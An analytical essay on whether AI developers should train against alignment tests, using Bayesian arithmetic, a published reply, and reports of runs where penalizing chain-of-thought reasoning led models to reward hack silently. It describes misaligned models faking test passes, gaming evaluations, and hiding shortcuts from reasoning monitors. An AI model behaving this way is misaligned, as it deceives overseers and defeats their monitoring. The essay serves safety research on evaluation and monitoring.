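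In MacDermott's example, developers have a list of training ideas, and a model trained with a random idea from the list has a 10% chance of being aligned. They also have an alignment test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is easy to get around, because any misaligned model that fails has very similar weights to a misaligned model that passes.

If the developers train until a model passes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is aligned:

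P(aligned | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%

The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 models.

| Stage | Aligned | Misaligned | Share aligned | Average runs needed for one such model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trained models | 100 | 900 | 10% | 1 |
| Pass the test | 90 | 90 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Also pass a second, independent test | 81 | 9 | 90% | 11.1 |

If the developers penalize failing during training instead, gradient descent can make a misaligned model pass by changing its weights slightly, and MacDermott expects this to happen. All the models would then pass, and about 10% would still be aligned. The 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% is a prediction about gradient descent.

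MacDermott compares this to finding a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. Stopping strangers in the street and asking them on the spot will probably find one. But if the searcher first puts up a poster with the sentence and offers a large prize for translating it, the next person to walk past can look up the answer and will be picked whether or not they speak French.

How much it helps to reject models that fail a test depends heavily on what share of models were aligned to begin with. If only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is just twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, the odds improve from 1:99 to 2:99, so a passing model is still only about 2% likely to be aligned. Several weak tests together could match one strong test, but only if they fail for different reasons. Researchers could check this by training a model against one test and measuring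 how much worse the others become at detecting the bad behavior that remains.

### Ideas that fail together

The calculation treats each training run as an independent draw. One reader objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may be fairly easy, in which case many will work, or so hard that almost none will.

Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that 20% of ideas work in the easy case and none in the hard case, so the average is still 10%. In the easy case, 26% of models pass the test, and 69% of those are aligned. In the hard case, 10% pass, and none are aligned. Developers who train until a model passes will eventually get a pass in either case, so they end up with an aligned model only about 35% of the time, not 50%.

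The number of failures before the pass also matters. A model that passes on the first attempt is 50% likely to be aligned, but one that passes after ten others have failed is only about 19% likely to be, because the failures make the hard case much more likely. Developers who ignored those failures would still estimate 50% and be badly overconfident.

### Learning from failures and choosing the highest score

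Real developers also look at which models failed and choose their next idea accordingly, rather than drawing ideas at random until one passes. This can be the best use of a good test, because it shows which methods to abandon. It also lets information from the test into the training process, though much more slowly than through a gradient. With enough rounds, the developers may overfit the test, as researchers can overfit a shared test set. MacDermott accepts this but expects it to be a much smaller problem than training on the test, since machine-learning researchers have reused validation data without much overfitting. That record comes from tasks like image classification, where the models could not recognize a test and behave differently during it.

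Developers also tend to choose the model with the highest score, and not the first one that is good enough. Imagine that 1% of candidates are misaligned models that game the test perfectly, so that they always score higher than honest ones. The chance that a batch of n candidates contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each trained model independently has a 1% chance of learning to game the test, the chance that at least one model in a batch does so is about 5% for a batch of five, 39% for 50 and over 99% for 500. If gaming the test also produces higher scores than honest performance, a developer who trains 500 models and keeps the highest scorer will almost certainly choose one that games the test.

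Accepting any model that reaches a pass mark avoids most of this problem. Using MacDermott's other numbers, 1,000 candidates would include ten that game the test, 89 other misaligned models that pass and 90 aligned models that pass. A developer who takes the first model to pass has about a 5% chance of getting one that games the test, and training more models doesn't increase that chance. Picking the best of many private versions for a leaderboard causes a similar problem, except that the highest score there may be due to luck.

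### When to train on the test

A published reply to MacDermott argues that the comparison leaves out something important, which is that training on a test can change how many models are aligned in the first place. In terms of odds,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

Rejecting models relies on the last factor, which is 9 in MacDermott's example and raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:9 to 1:1. Training on the test may reduce this factor to 1, so that developers learn nothing from a pass. But if training also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the result is better than the 50% they would get by rejecting models, and it takes one run instead of 5.6. If the share rises only to 30%, keeping the test for the end would have been better.

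MacDermott's assumption that passing and failing models are close together doesn't settle whether the penalty will produce real alignment or teach the model to fake it. According to the reply, the effect also depends on what the rest of the loss favors and on when the penalty applies. A network early in training may be unable to fake good behavior, and if its values become fixed early, a penalty at that stage could produce real alignment that lasts. The same penalty applied to a capable model might only teach it to fake. No experiment in this dispute establishes how often values become fixed in this way.

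If each run costs billions of dollars, developers may be able to discard only a few. With three runs and an 18% pass rate, the chance that at least one model passes is 1 − 0.82³, or about 45%. More than half the time, they would have no passing model and might release one that had failed. A small budget therefore strengthens the case for using the test to improve training, even if this makes the test less reliable.

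According to the reply, training on a badly chosen test can also make things worse. Suppose the test counts the mistakes a model confesses to and treats fewer as better. An honest model with small faults would do badly and a dishonest one could pass by admitting nothing, so training on this test would favor the dishonest model.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers monitor the written reasoning of language models for signs of misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Google accidentally subjected this reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) during a training run.

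Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the company's safety report for a small run that did not contribute to any released model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

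Someone who counted only suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent. If the total rose in line with the signs of hacking, it would reach 126, with 46 silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Reinforcement learning might have increased the total even without the penalty, but the penalty did not prevent the increase.

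This is the direction MacDermott's argument predicts, but the effect was partial, as the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts. The result comes from one small run, and similar accidents elsewhere may have done less harm. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT) to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. OpenAI found that some of its graders had also had access to the reasoning of models in training, but presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (reinforcement learning) mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

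The difference may arise because a grader can read the reasoning without penalizing anything useful to the model. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sources of reward conflict. Its main example is a coding model that earns reward for passing tests and loses some if a monitor catches it planning to cheat. When cheating is the easiest way to pass, the model gets the most reward by cheating without writing about it. If it were impossible to cheat on the tests, the same penalty would give the model no reason to hide anything.

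Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use their findings to fix training environments, which removes opportunities to cheat instead of penalizing the model for mentioning that it cheats. Some pressure toward silent cheating remains, however. If Google fixed only the environments where a monitor had flagged a problem, later models would still train in those where models cheat silently.
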